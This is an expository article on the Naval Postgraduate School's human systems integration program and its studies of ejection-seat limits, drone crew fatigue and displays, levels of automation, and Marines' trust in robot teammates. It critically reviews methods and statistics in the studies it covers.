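# The Naval Postgraduate School's Human Systems Integration Program and Its Research on People Working with Automation

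## The program and what it teaches

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, is the US Navy's graduate university. Its students are mostly mid-career military officers from the Navy, the other services and allied countries, along with Defense Department civilians. Since 2003, NPS has taught human systems integration (HSI), which means treating operators, maintainers and trainers as parts of a military system when designing and buying it. The program belongs to the Department of Operations Research, which mainly teaches officers to apply mathematics and statistics to military decisions. HSI faculty and students have also done research on topics including fatigue in drone crews and ships' watch schedules, and people elsewhere at NPS have studied trust in robots. It is hard to establish whether any of this work shaped the Navy's thinking about human control of autonomous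 systems.

HSI answers the old complaint that in military procurement, nobody asks how many sailors a system needs, how big they can be or how long they will take to train until engineers have settled the hardware and the government has signed the contract. By then, changing the design is expensive, so the service selects people more narrowly, trains them for longer, or puts up with the errors. Deborah Swain, a defense contractor in the first class to finish the online master's degree, described the alternative to the Naval Postgraduate School's news office as "designing for the human from every facet of the design."

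In the catalog entry for the degree, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Human Systems Integration*, the faculty divide the subject into eight domains. Manpower is the number of people a system needs. Personnel is the kind of people, meaning their aptitudes, skills and bodies, and training is whatever it takes to get them ready. Human factors engineering fits controls, displays and workspaces to what people can see, reach and remember. System safety deals with accidents, health hazards with slower harm such as noise or fumes, survivability with keeping the crew alive under attack, and habitability with bunks, food and the rest of daily life aboard. (Further down the same entry, safety and health become a single domain, so counts vary.)

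The domains have to be considered together because improving one can make another worse. A designer who cuts a ship's crew by a third lowers manpower costs for the life of the ship, but the remaining sailors each have to know more jobs, which raises training costs, and they probably get less sleep.

### An ejection seat and a limit on who may fly

Thomas Jones examined a tradeoff of this kind in *Certified Ejection Seat Weight Ranges and their Effects on Personnel Selection* (2014). Lawrence Shattuck, who directed the HSI program, supervised the project, and the school keeps it in its *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Certificate Program* archive. Ejection seats in Navy jets such as the F/A-18 were certified only for aircrew weighing 136 to 213 pounds.

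The U.S. Navy's *T-45A UJPT, E2-C2, ADV, & IUT Eng-15* (2003), part of a guide for student pilots to the Navy's jet trainer, explains the physical reasons for the limits. The shock of the catapult that ejects the seat puts someone lighter than 136 pounds at greater risk. Someone heavier than 213 pounds may not rise far enough for the parachute to fill at low altitude, or to clear the aircraft's tail.

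The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3710.37A* (2006) allowed people weighing 103 to 245 pounds to enter flight training, subject to separate limits for each seat. That range is 142 pounds wide, compared with 77 for the seat. A person weighing 125 pounds could therefore train as a naval aviator but could not enter the strike pipeline, the training track for jets that fly from carriers.

Women weigh less than men on average, so the 33 pounds missing at the bottom of the seat's weight range excluded far more of them. According to Jones, the limit kept 38% of women and 8% of men out of the strike pipeline between 2008 and 2013. At those rates, if 100 women and 100 men met every other requirement, 62 of the women and 92 of the men would remain eligible. Women would fall from half of the pool to about 40% before any instructor had seen them fly.

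The Navy had several ways to respond, each placing the burden on a different domain. It could pay to modify the seat. The 2003 guide described modifications, with a new catapult cartridge and rocket propellant, for people weighing 100 to 245 pounds, yet Jones was still dealing with the narrow range eleven years later. The Navy could also keep the limits and accept fewer candidates, or let lighter and heavier people fly with the existing seat and accept the added risk to them.

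Jones wanted the Navy to reconsider the risk because he thought the command that oversees naval aircraft had set an overly conservative level, using a specification based on an outdated survey of body sizes. He wanted limits that reflected actual ejection mishaps and the Navy's current aviators. The extra danger to a 125-pound pilot is the chance that she has to eject, multiplied by the added chance of injury if she does. Ejections are rare, which keeps that danger small. But the added chance of injury is hard to estimate, because the limits kept people of her weight out of these seats and there cannot have been many cases to study.

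Jones had a point about the survey's age. Nine years later, the U.S. Navy's *Navy Launches Historic Aircrew Study to Update Size Requirements* (2023) announced the first comprehensive study of aircrew body size since 1964 and the first to include women. The Navy planned to take 32 measurements from each of more than 4,000 people. The announcement does not mention Jones, and his project may have had nothing to do with the study. NETC, the Navy's education and training command, still lists the same outer weight limits of 103 to 245 pounds, and applicants must fit the aircraft of at least two pipelines.

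### Terms for people who supervise machines

Attention and judgment are harder to measure than weight, and more questions about them arise when a machine does part of the work. A few terms from human factors research recur in the NPS studies, and the example of one drone operator is enough to explain them.

The operator sets a route and an altitude, the autopilot flies them, and she watches and steps in when the mission changes or something breaks. This is called supervisory control, as opposed to steering continuously by hand. Her workload is the demand her tasks place on her limited attention and mental capacity. It can be close to zero for three hours and then climb steeply when she has to attend to the video, the radio and a fuel warning at once.

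Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A pilot might notice the fuel figure dropping and realize there is a leak, but fail to anticipate that the aircraft will not reach the runway.

Trust is an attitude. A pilot trusts the autopilot if she expects it to help her do the job when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something if it fails. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the autopilot engaged in bad weather. The two can differ, though people often confuse them. She may distrust the autopilot but rely on it because she has no time to fly by hand, or trust it completely but take the controls because her commander insists. A questionnaire about her trust is therefore poor evidence of whether she relies on it.

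The HSI domains become relevant again when somebody proposes giving the operator a second drone. On paper, this halves the manpower per aircraft, but the actual saving depends on her workload and on how much of each aircraft's situation she can keep in mind.

### Teachers, courses and the move online

Nita Lewis Shattuck founded the resident master's degree in 2003, according to her curriculum vitae. She had come to NPS three years earlier with a doctorate in behavioral science and a background in aircrew research for the Air Force and the Navy. She published as Nita Lewis Miller into the early 2010s, so much of the program's early work carries that name. She directed the program until 2008, according to her NPS faculty profile, *Nita Lewis Shattuck*. Lawrence Shattuck joined in 2005 and also became its director, as he writes in his *Professional History*. He was a retired Army colonel who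 had spent his last ten years of service running the engineering psychology program at West Point, according to the school's biography *Larry Shattuck*. Michael McCauley, another human factors researcher at the school, studied drone crews and co-wrote a paper with Nita Shattuck on how sailors sleep in rough seas.

Her main subject was sleep, and students called her "Dr. Snooze." Most of the papers in her curriculum vitae concern fatigue, watch schedules and rest, and even her 2008 report on Predator drone crews is about shift work. She and Lawrence Shattuck also developed a model of decision making that covers both human and technological agents, and their 2006 paper on it won a journal's best-paper award. But the HSI program's founders did not work mainly on automation during their careers.

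The resident degree takes two years, longer than many employers would spare their staff. The Air Force, NASA and three of the Navy's equipment-buying commands asked for a program that staff could take without leaving their jobs. The school created a one-year certificate of four online courses, which it announced in *NPS Launches Online Human Systems Integration Program*. An Air Force research wing paid to develop the first course, and thirty students enrolled.

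Sources differ on the year the online certificate began. WSCUC, which accredits NPS, lists 2008 as the year of implementation in its entry for the online version, *Human Systems Integration Certificate*, and gives the same year for a campus version. But the school's instructional designers recalled that Lawrence Shattuck first brought them the idea in November 2008, and the first class began on a July 6, which must have been in 2009. That year also fits Shattuck's remark at the launch that the faculty had been teaching HSI in residence for over six years. WSCUC's date may refer to approval or to the campus version.

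One of the first online students was Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician who had been the HSI lead at an Air Force directorate for unmanned aircraft including the Predator and the Reaper. He told the school that all the HSI he had known before was "ad hoc and learned on the job." Given his former post, his remark is better evidence of the need for the certificate than the sponsors' praise. Alternatives were limited, and the Department of Defense's *DoD HSI Course Catalog* (2012) lists the Defense Acquisition University's own HSI module at about two hours. The NPS certificate took a year and cost government employees $2,000 a course.

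At the launch, Nita Shattuck, then Nita Miller, adapted the stock phrase "the human in the loop," saying that federal agencies were coming to recognize that "the human is the loop." She was talking about procurement and about documenting what people can and cannot do so that the whole system performs well, not about autonomous weapons.

An online master's degree followed in fall 2011, at the request of the Navy office that sponsored the resident degree. WSCUC also dates it to 2011. The school limited the online program to 30 students a year. The first graduating class had eight members: a Navy officer, six civilian employees of the Navy and Marine Corps, and Swain.

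Four courses form the core of all this teaching. Students begin with policy, the domains, and the limits of human performance under stress. They then study the stages through which the Defense Department buys and maintains a system, methods for making trade-offs when money is short, and case studies. Master's students add statistics and experimental design, systems engineering, cost estimation, and test and evaluation. These courses teach arguments that engineers and budget officers recognize, which students will need to persuade them to change a design. Resident students write a thesis, while online students complete two quarters of capstone work.

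In the catalog, the faculty expect online graduates to have a basic knowledge of every domain and to manage "elementary tradeoffs." They expect slightly more of resident graduates, who should have a thorough background and be able to negotiate trade-offs with specialists and with people who have no technical training. Both groups study attention, memory, situation awareness, stress, fatigue and human error.

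The published outcomes don't include trust in automation, and no course title mentions autonomy. The closest match in the 2012 descriptions is a course on team performance that covers "dynamic task allocation," which could include shifting work between people and machines. In the same Department of Defense catalog, the Air Force Institute of Technology lists automation as a topic in its introductory human factors course. Teachers cover more than a catalog can show, and students choose their own thesis subjects. But according to the published descriptions, NPS was training people to influence the purchase of military systems in general, without particular emphasis on autonomous ones.

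The resident degree's sponsor was N12/13, an office on the Navy's personnel staff, when the school posted its page for the degree, *Human Systems Integration (362)*. Officers who finish receive a subspecialty code, 4600P, that identifies them as HSI specialists.

The archive is a poor guide to the program's output. The school files 283 publications under the certificate, but the first ones listed include studies of canceled funds, telework and contract management that have little to do with HSI.

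### Where the program stands in 2026

The online master's has stopped taking students. In spring 2024 NPS was still inviting applications for the fall on its *Human Systems Integration* admissions page, with a deadline of July 8. A later version of the page states that the program "is not accepting applications at this time" and gives no reason. By October 2026 the degree had also disappeared from NPS's *Non-Resident Degree Programs*, which still lists the department's online degrees in cost estimating and systems analysis.

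The resident degree's status is less clear. The catalog still lists its requirements, with one course plan for Navy and Marine Corps officers and another for everyone else. But the 2026 entry for the Naval Postgraduate School's *Department of Operations Research* lists five degrees, none of them in HSI. Most likely, the degree still exists officially but no longer admits students, though one of the two pages may be out of date.

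The certificate is still one of the department's six. Its catalog entry, *Human Systems Integration Certificate*, lists an acquisition track, which is essentially the original four courses, and a technical track with more on human performance, safety and health. However, the certificate's admissions page shows no upcoming application deadlines, so it is unclear whether new students can currently be admitted.

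Most of the people who built the program, including Lawrence Shattuck and McCauley, are no longer on the faculty list. Christopher McClernon, a co-author of Nita Shattuck's recent sleep studies, is not listed either, although the admissions pages still give his address for questions. Claire Modica, a Navy lieutenant commander who joined the faculty in 2023, is the certificate's program officer, academic associate and program manager. Nita Shattuck has been professor emerita since October 2024 and volunteers with the school's Crew Endurance Team, where she advises on a three-year study of sailors' sleep that she designed.

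## Drone crews, displays and fatigue, 2003 to 2016

Someone who supervises a distant machine knows only what its sensors pick up and what her screen shows. Nita and Lawrence Shattuck built their model of decision making around that dependence. Miller and Shattuck (2004), in *A Process Model of Situated Cognition in Military Command and Control*, called it the dynamic model of situated cognition. (Miller is Nita Shattuck.)

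The model has six stages. The first is the true state of the world. The second is the part of it that sensors detect, and the third is the part that reaches the operator's own screen, which depends on the designers' choices and on what she has hidden. The fourth is what she notices, the fifth is what she takes it to mean, and the sixth is what she expects to happen next. The last three are the usual levels of situation awareness.

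Miller and Shattuck put a "lens" before each of the three human stages. Each lens contains a person's orders, her service's doctrine, her experience and the local situation. The lenses affect what she pays attention to, how she fits the information together and what she predicts.

Errors at one stage carry into later ones. If a sensor reports a decoy as a tank, the screen shows a tank, and an operator who reads the screen perfectly will still be wrong. In 2004 Miller and Shattuck wrote that an operator's knowledge could be no better than what the sensors had detected. They later allowed that experience could fill some of the gaps, since someone who knows how enemy columns move may correctly guess at a vehicle that no sensor found. A wrong guess, however, adds a new error to the earlier ones.

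### The attack on the USS Stark

Their example was the USS Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit it with two missiles and killed 37 of the crew. Iraq was at war with Iran, and the United States had sided with Iraq.

At 7:55 that evening, an American radar plane picked up the fighter about 200 miles from the ship. It was a French-made Mirage, which was automatically labeled "friendly" although the pilot was probably Iraqi. Bad weather had cut the range of the Stark's own radar, so the crew depended on the radar plane's data, including the label. A crew member had also silenced the audible alarms on the equipment that warns of hostile radar.

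Over the next 72 minutes, information got lost at three stages. At 8:58 the fighter turned toward the ship and sped up. Sensors detected the turn, the screens showed it, and the crew saw it but did not recognize a threat. At 9:05 the fighter turned straight at the ship. That turn also appeared on the screens, but nobody noticed it. At 9:07 the pilot fired the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles, and no sensor detected the launch. A lookout saw the missile, but his warning did not reach the ship's combat center before it hit.

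This is a good argument against blaming the crew alone, but a weaker test of the model, because Miller and Shattuck knew the outcome and the lens could have explained the opposite outcome as well. The crew had reasons to think of Iraq as a friend. But a briefing five months earlier had named Iraqi aircraft firing at unidentified radar contacts as the greatest threat, and two advisories that same week had warned of a change in Iraqi tactics. If the crew had challenged the fighter in time, those warnings would have explained why. The model is more useful as a checklist for investigators. For example, it would lead them to check what the officer in charge of the combat center knew, and they would find that he had missed the intelligence briefings.

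Miller and Shattuck (2005), in *Applying a Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to the Investigation of Mishaps*, used the model in the same way to examine the submarine USS Greeneville's 2001 collision with a Japanese ship off Hawaii.

### Small drones at Camp Roberts

NPS flew small drones in field trials at Camp Roberts, a National Guard base in California, where faculty could watch them in use. *Human Systems Integration and Automation Issues in Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (McCauley and Matsangas, 2004) combined observations from the trials with a review of earlier research. An Army and NASA aviation office paid for the work.

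At the time, the Army assigned up to 24 people to a set of three drones, with one usually in the air. McCauley and Matsangas call 24 people per flying drone the worst case. A control station held two operators, often joined by an image analyst and a unit leader, or two to four people per flying drone. The total crew size matters for the unit's cost, while the number in the control station is more relevant to what a single operator might be able to handle.

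McCauley and Matsangas saw an aircraft mishap about every other day. With 8 to 12 hours of flying a day, that is roughly one per 16 to 24 flight hours. This is a rough estimate because no official record existed, but experienced military operators told them that their own type of drone lasted about 20 flight hours. The Predator, a far larger aircraft, had one serious accident per 3,100 hours, according to the Pentagon. McCauley and Matsangas also thought their estimate agreed with Pentagon figures of 11 to 44 hours between failures for larger drones, but the two aren't comparable because the Pentagon figures are for maintenance-related cancellations, not crashes.

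Some drones ran out of fuel. Most had no fuel gauge, so crews relied on an estimated flight time, and the reserve ran out on hot days or when a few more minutes over the target seemed valuable. An investigator could classify such an accident as operator error or bad design. These choices may help explain why two accident reviews that McCauley and Matsangas cite differ so much. One found human-systems problems in 33 of 48 drone mishaps, and the other found human error in 32% of 56 Army accidents.

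They also stressed that small drones "do not detect, classify, or identify anything." People did that by watching video. With a small fixed camera, mild turbulence moved the picture up and down by almost a full frame several times a second, and observers struggled to find a military vehicle parked in the open at a crossroads they already knew about. A stabilized camera that could pan and zoom worked far better but weighed more.

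### How long a target stays on the screen

Even a steady picture may move too fast. In a 2001 experiment that McCauley and Matsangas cite, people took 2.8 seconds on average to find a target in a photograph of a natural scene. They compared this with the time a target would stay in view of a drone flying at constant speed, with a stabilized camera and a 30-degree field of view. They published a chart without a formula, but their assumptions are enough to reconstruct one if the camera points straight down. From height h, the camera covers a stretch of ground 2h·tan(15°) long. At speed v, a fixed point therefore stays in view for

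t = 2h·tan(15°) / v

At 500 feet, the stretch is about 82 meters long. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers it in 2.9 seconds, barely longer than the average search.

The chart, however, seems to use half that distance. Its time axis ends at 12 seconds, but the formula gives 22 seconds for the slowest and highest flight shown, at 40 km/h and 1,500 feet. Halving the distance gives 11 seconds, which fits on the axis. If the halved distance is right, the target is in view for only 1.5 seconds at 500 feet and 100 km/h, and the drone has to fly at about 950 feet to keep it in view for the 2.8 seconds the analyst needs. With the full distance, 480 feet is enough. The stated assumptions don't explain the halving, so it may be a mistake. McCauley and Matsangas concluded that detection is likely only above 500 feet, which is compatible with either distance.

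The 2.8 seconds is an average from still photographs, not a threshold at which people start to succeed. At 2,000 feet, a drone could sweep the search area at Camp Roberts, about 2 by 3 kilometers, in 7 passes, compared with 25 at 500 feet (assuming a square picture and no overlap). But at 2,000 feet the fixed camera showed vehicles too small and blurred to find.

Two years later, people watching drone video again failed to detect some targets that were in view. *Using the Dynamic Model of Situated Cognition to Assess Network Centric Warfare* (Shattuck, Miller and Miller, 2007) applied the model's six stages to 12 drone searches at Camp Roberts in the fall of 2006. In each search, one to three drones had 40 minutes to find four sport utility vehicles playing the enemy. Other NPS researchers were comparing search routes from a computer model with routes that experienced operators chose. To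 see how much information from the ground reached the people watching the video, Shattuck and colleagues collected GPS tracks of every drone and vehicle and recorded the conversations in the command post.

In the run that the researchers describe in detail, tracking software counted 22 occasions when a drone had a vehicle in view. Observers reported six sightings, none of which matched any of the 22. Strict scoring would count these results as 22 misses and six false alarms, but the researchers, who were in the room, had seen some of the vehicles on the video themselves and confirmed the locations with the commander of the mock enemy.

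The software was at fault because it checked the drone's position and camera angle but ignored distance, so a drone 50 miles away could have scored a hit. It also counted glimpses as short as 17 milliseconds. The video, too, sometimes reached the command post up to 15 minutes late, which made it hard to match a sighting to a position.

Shattuck and colleagues credit the model with exposing the fault, which the developers then corrected. They go too far in saying that the study validates the model's usefulness, since anyone who compared the software's hits with the video would probably have found the same problem. Still, without a check of some kind, the faulty measuring tool would have made the operators look incompetent. Shattuck and colleagues do not report which search method found more vehicles.

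### How much to hand over to the machine

Operators told McCauley and Matsangas that most small-drone missions needed a new plan partway through. A simple choice between manual and automatic flight is therefore unhelpful, because the operator has to be able to change the plan without taking over the flying. McCauley and Matsangas described the options in between using a ten-level scale that the engineer Thomas Sheridan published in 1992.

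At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if she approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs her. At level 8 it acts and informs her only if she asks, and at level 9 only if it determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to her.

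The step from level 5 to level 6 may matter most for an operator with several drones. At level 6, the system carries out a suggestion even if she is busy with another aircraft and doesn't respond, which it would not do at level 5.

A single number is too crude to describe a whole drone's automation. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A drone that automatically highlights every possible vehicle but cannot fire without a command would be highly automated in the first function and hardly automated in the last.

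McCauley and Matsangas proposed their own division of labor between people and machines. Machines would run the autopilot, correct for wind and keep sensors locked on targets. People and machines would share navigation, takeoff, landing and control of the camera. Only people would set the mission's objectives and tactics, recall the drone or launch weapons. McCauley and Matsangas called the division a first approximation, but they intended this last group of tasks to stay with people however sophisticated the technology became.

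They had insisted that people identify targets, but none of the three lists includes that task. The omission matters because a person who launches a weapon at whatever the software marks as hostile depends on that mark, just as the Stark's crew depended on the word "friendly."

They also described how a crew can miss a failure when the automation mostly works. A drone was flying home to Camp Roberts with the autopilot holding its altitude and heading, while the crew occasionally glanced at a small backup display. The drone began to descend, probably because of a software error that lowered the landing gear and cut the power. Nobody noticed until the picture stopped moving and one operator said, "I think we may have crashed!" His three teammates did not believe him until they saw that the screen showed a close-up of the ground.

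McCauley and Matsangas suggest that the crew trusted the autopilot too much. They may be right, but they observed only that the crew relied on it. The crew might have doubted the autopilot and still looked away because they were tired or had nothing to do. Teaching operators how often an autopilot fails helps if they trust it too much, but bored operators need an alarm or a different job.

McCauley later supervised an experiment on another remedy, a better display. In *Single operator control of multiple uninhabited air vehicles situational awareness requirement* (2008), Sebalj had participants supervise four simulated drones and decide which one to send back to a target on the ground. They worked with and without an extra display that showed where all the drones were in relation to one another. With it, they picked the drone closest to the target more accurately but, contrary to Sebalj's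 expectations, did not reassign the drones faster.

The gain in accuracy is not surprising, since a map almost directly shows which drone is nearest. Reading a second screen also takes time, which could have offset any time the map saved. Sebalj concluded that people who control several drones should have a display like this. But his experiment does not establish that one person can safely manage four real drones, because he tested the display, not the number of aircraft, and used stationary targets.

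### Tired Predator crews

Because drone crews work on the ground, a fresh crew can take over while the aircraft stays in the air. The Defense Department's 2005 plan for unmanned aircraft therefore stated that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance." Changing crews was supposed to make fatigue manageable, but it requires enough fresh crews. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008), in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, studied a squadron that had too few. Nita Shattuck was a co-author, and Tvaryanas later became one of the first online HSI students.

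The squadron worked around the clock at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A 2005 survey had found its members more tired and burned out than the crews of AWACS radar planes. Its pilots had been changing shifts every week, with four days off in every fourteen. The squadron then moved to six days on and three off, changing shifts every month. Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators in December 2006, expecting them to be less tired.

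Nearly half the crew members scored above 10 on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, which measures a person's chances of dozing off in eight everyday situations and runs from 0 to 24. The researchers considered sleepiness above that level a risk to job performance. About 40% of crew members reported a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the control station during a very boring period. They slept an average of 6.4 hours a day. General fatigue scores were about as bad as the year before, though the report is inconsistent about whether one measure of concentration had become worse.

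The new schedule may not have been tested fairly for everyone. Before the change, the sensor operators rotated only every three months. If they moved to the monthly schedule along with the pilots, their body clocks had to adjust more often, which could have hidden some improvement among the pilots.

The results are also limited because the participants were volunteers from one squadron, describing their own sleep at a single point in time. The researchers wrote the question about dozing in the control station themselves, and nobody had validated it. It asked about the chance of falling asleep, so the 40% is not a count of people who did.

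Tvaryanas and colleagues blamed a shortage of people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, while the responsible Air Force command required 12. The researchers ran four shift patterns through a computer model of fatigue, all with the same six days on and three off because the squadron could not spare anyone. None did better than the existing schedule, and the researchers wrote that this demonstrated the need for more staff. The simulation suggests that rearranging the shifts would not have helped. The researchers did not test whether more crews would have helped, though that is a reasonable inference from the hours people need for recovery.

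The finding complicates plans to save manpower by giving each operator more drones, since a station that runs day and night needs several crews no matter how many aircraft it controls. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started a program that aimed to have 30 people run 300 vehicles. DARPA ended the program about two years into a four-year plan and left the problem to two larger aircraft programs.

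Others at NPS studied whether a pilot can supervise a drone while flying another aircraft. McMullen and Grass (2013), in *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, tested this in a simulator at the school's MOVES Institute, a modeling and simulation center outside the HSI program. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* (2025) still described one pilot supervising several drones as a likely feature of future air combat. In a later NPS study, *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, five of six operators violated airspace limits when they managed more than one drone from the ground.

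## Trust in robots and control of several aircraft, 2017 to 2026

Most of the later NPS research on trust and teaming came from outside the HSI degree. The Information Sciences department did the largest share, and the MOVES Institute built the game for an experiment with Marines. Mollie McGuire, a cognitive psychologist in Information Sciences, ran or co-supervised all three experiments described below. The student authors came from simulation, information warfare, and mechanical and aerospace engineering.

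Some of them called their own subject "human systems integration" but used the term more narrowly than the HSI program did. Wilcox and Chenoweth (2017), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Immediate Actions*, used it to mean the interaction between a robot and the person working with it, which was a small part of what the HSI faculty taught.

### A robot in the fire team

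Wilcox and Chenoweth, both Marine captains, wrote the ninth in a series of NPS theses for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which had started looking into UTACC in 2013. The original idea was for several drones and ground robots to help a reconnaissance team. By 2017 the idea was for one ground robot to replace the automatic rifleman, one of the four members of a fire team. The robot was supposed to reduce the demands on Marines' attention, but having to steer it from a tablet would increase them, because the person steering stops watching for the enemy.

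Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, used a design method from Matthew Johnson's 2014 doctoral dissertation. Johnson starts from interdependence, the ways in which teammates need or could use each other's help, rather than from how much a robot can do alone. He wants designers to give a team three properties. Observability means that members can see what the others are doing and what information they have. Predictability means that they can anticipate each other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that they can influence each other, whether by an order or just a warning. All three apply in both directions, so the robot must also be able to observe, predict and influence what the Marines do.

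To find out where these properties matter, the designer makes a table of the abilities a task requires. For each ability, she rates how well the robot, the team leader or another Marine could manage alone, and how much the others could help. The concern is an unreliable performer whose teammates cannot help, because nobody will catch the mistake.

Wilcox and Chenoweth applied this to a fire team's drills for meeting the enemy. One task was finding cover, which they split into locating the enemy, spotting obstacles in between, and judging the obstacles' size and material. Teammates can help each other locate the enemy, so the robot has to pass on what its sensors detect and accept the same information from Marines. Wilcox and Chenoweth thought nobody would have time under fire to help with the other steps. The robot could spot obstacles but could not tell what they were made of, which matters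 because a bush can be the right size and in the right place but still not stop bullets.

They saw no way for Marines to make up for this weakness, but they also listed searching for cover among a team's continuous tasks. If the team is always searching, a Marine might have time to point out a wall before the shooting starts.

In other drills, Wilcox and Chenoweth expected the robot to contribute more, because it could measure distances and count ammunition better than a Marine under fire. They proposed that it direct the humans to raise or lower their rate of fire. For the buddy rush, in which one member shoots while another runs forward, they concluded that teammates could not help the robot with its part and that it would have to act by itself, "when triggered." Its part includes shooting, whereas McCauley and Matsangas had reserved the launch of weapons for people.

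Wilcox and Chenoweth did all of this analysis on paper. They deliberately assumed abilities that robots did not yet have, and compared these with the abilities of a human team working as intended. An engineer could use their tables to decide what to build, but the tables are not evidence that a fire team with a robot would fight better than four Marines.

In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, Fout and Ploski (2018) asked what information such a fire team should exchange with the commanders above it. A follow-on project produced a checklist for small-unit leaders to go through before using robots. Although this line of research was built around replacing the automatic rifleman, Miller and Boger (2019), in their summary of the follow-on project, *Designing and Provisioning for a Consistent C2 Approach for Marine-Machine Teaming*, recommended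 judging a new system by what it adds to a unit, not by what it saves by replacing something.

Two NPS graduates, Kenton Comstock and Steven Krajewski, argued for interdependence in the Marine Corps Gazette (2019). They thought that levels of autonomy, such as the ten that McCauley and Matsangas had used, could not describe what people and machines can do together. They gave the example of a squad clearing a house. Without coordination, even a capable team may enter a room that another has already cleared. They have a point, but the ten-level scale does specify what a machine does when its operator fails to respond, and a designer who thinks only about teamwork could leave that unspecified.

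Comstock and Krajewski also wrote that observability, predictability and directability would make trust possible if Marines trained with their robots. They cited no experiment that tested this.

### A teammate that steals

Researchers had mostly studied how people lose trust in machines that make mistakes. *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (Clark, 2018) compared mistakes with apparent bad faith. A machine may have no intentions, but its programmer or a hacker who takes control of it may.

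Clark described the setup in a talk at NPS, *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (2018). Each of 106 participants worked with an automated teammate called BRIAN. They earned points together by searching for things on a screen, and the participant could then invest points in BRIAN, which decided how to share the profits. BRIAN lost all the invested points through an error in one condition and stole them in the other. The loss was the same in both conditions, so a difference in trust should come from how participants understood it.

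Participants reported significantly less trust in BRIAN after the theft than after the error. The amounts they invested also matched their reported trust better than their reliance on BRIAN did. This suggests that watching whether people use a machine can be a poor way to measure their trust in it.

Clark also found that the difference in behavior between theft and error was larger among people who had invested more. This result is harder to interpret because participants chose how much to invest, and those who invested a lot may have been different to begin with.

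Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues got a different result in a similar game that paired people with a human or machine partner. Failures of ability had the largest effect, ahead of failures of integrity. Whether theft does more damage than incompetence may therefore depend on the game, and possibly on whether players believe a machine can steal.

### Forty Marines and a hidden driver

Yurkovich (2020), a Marine major taking the MOVES master's degree, asked in *This Is My Robot* whether Marines would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. He also wrote a conference paper on the experiment, *This is my robot* (2020), with McGuire, Christian Fitzpatrick and Glenn Hodges.

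He had reason to be unsure of the answer, because in the thesis he quotes earlier research by Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder in which people more often chose search plans that a person had helped a machine to learn, but trusted those plans less. In the conference paper, he and his colleagues cite the same researchers as finding more trust.

The participants were 40 infantrymen at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina, nearly all in the last week of an advanced course. Each man first did a counting task, typing how many red blocks he had seen on a screen. This task represented the other work a squad leader does during an attack. Each man then played a video game in which he steered a small tracked robot through corridors, rooms and a courtyard.

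Nineteen of the Marines thought they were teaching the robot. They were asked to show it how to do each task in the game, and a diagram of a neural network changed after every repetition. The other 21 did the same tasks to learn what an off-the-shelf robot could do. The game did not actually record how anyone wanted the robot to behave.

Next, each Marine chose whether to use a real robot by remote control or in autonomous mode to search a courtyard and a building. This choice was also fake, because the researchers pretended the controller was broken if he asked for remote control.

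The robot had no autonomy and was driven by a researcher who stayed out of sight. For a Marine who had "trained" it, the driver copied four of his habits from the game: his speed across the courtyard, whether he inspected a suspicious box, whether he peeked into rooms before entering, and his search pattern. For the comparison group, the driver followed the same script every time. During the search, the Marine did the counting task again, wearing glasses that tracked how often he looked at the robot's video. He then filled in a 12-question trust survey on a scale from 1 to 7.

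| Measure | Marines who "trained" the robot | Marines with the off-the-shelf robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose autonomous mode | 12 of 19 (63%) | 9 of 21 (43%) | .167 |
| Average trust score | 4.79 | 4.96 | .75 |
| Average looks at the robot's video | 37.2 | 36.6 | .82 |
| Average time in the game | 1,150 seconds | 898 seconds | .029 |

Yurkovich had predicted that more of the Marines who trained the robot would choose autonomous mode. More did, but a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about one time in six even if training made no difference. The Marines also chose before seeing the real robot move, so their choice shows what they expected of it. The two groups heard different descriptions as well, and the researchers told the comparison group that its autonomous mode was "currently the best in the Silicon Valley industry," which may have made it more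 attractive.

Trust was slightly lower among the Marines who had trained the robot, the opposite of the prediction, and the difference was not significant. The published figures are confusing here, because Yurkovich and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.181 and 0.172 for the trust scores. A standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. If these were standard deviations, the test statistic would be

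t = (4.96 − 4.79) / √(0.181²/19 + 0.172²/21) ≈ 3.0

and the difference would be highly significant. The published value is 0.669. The numbers fit if they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each average and already take the group's size into account:

t = (4.96 − 4.79) / √(0.181² + 0.172²) ≈ 0.68

The mislabeling does not affect the trust result, but it inflates another. The Marines who trained the robot spent about four minutes longer in the game, and the paper reports an effect size of 3.017, which would mean that the averages were three standard deviations apart. That calculation used the same kind of mislabeled figures. The test statistic of 2.05 implies an effect size of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

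Even the smaller figure calls for caution, because neither of the two hypotheses concerned game time and it was the only significant result among eight comparisons. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third. If the difference is real, the Marines may have taken more care because they believed the robot was learning from them, which doesn't mean they trusted it more.

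The researchers also say they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is for paired measurements, in two comparisons between separate groups. Groups of 19 and 21 people can't be paired one to one, so the researchers probably ran the similar rank-sum test and gave the wrong name.

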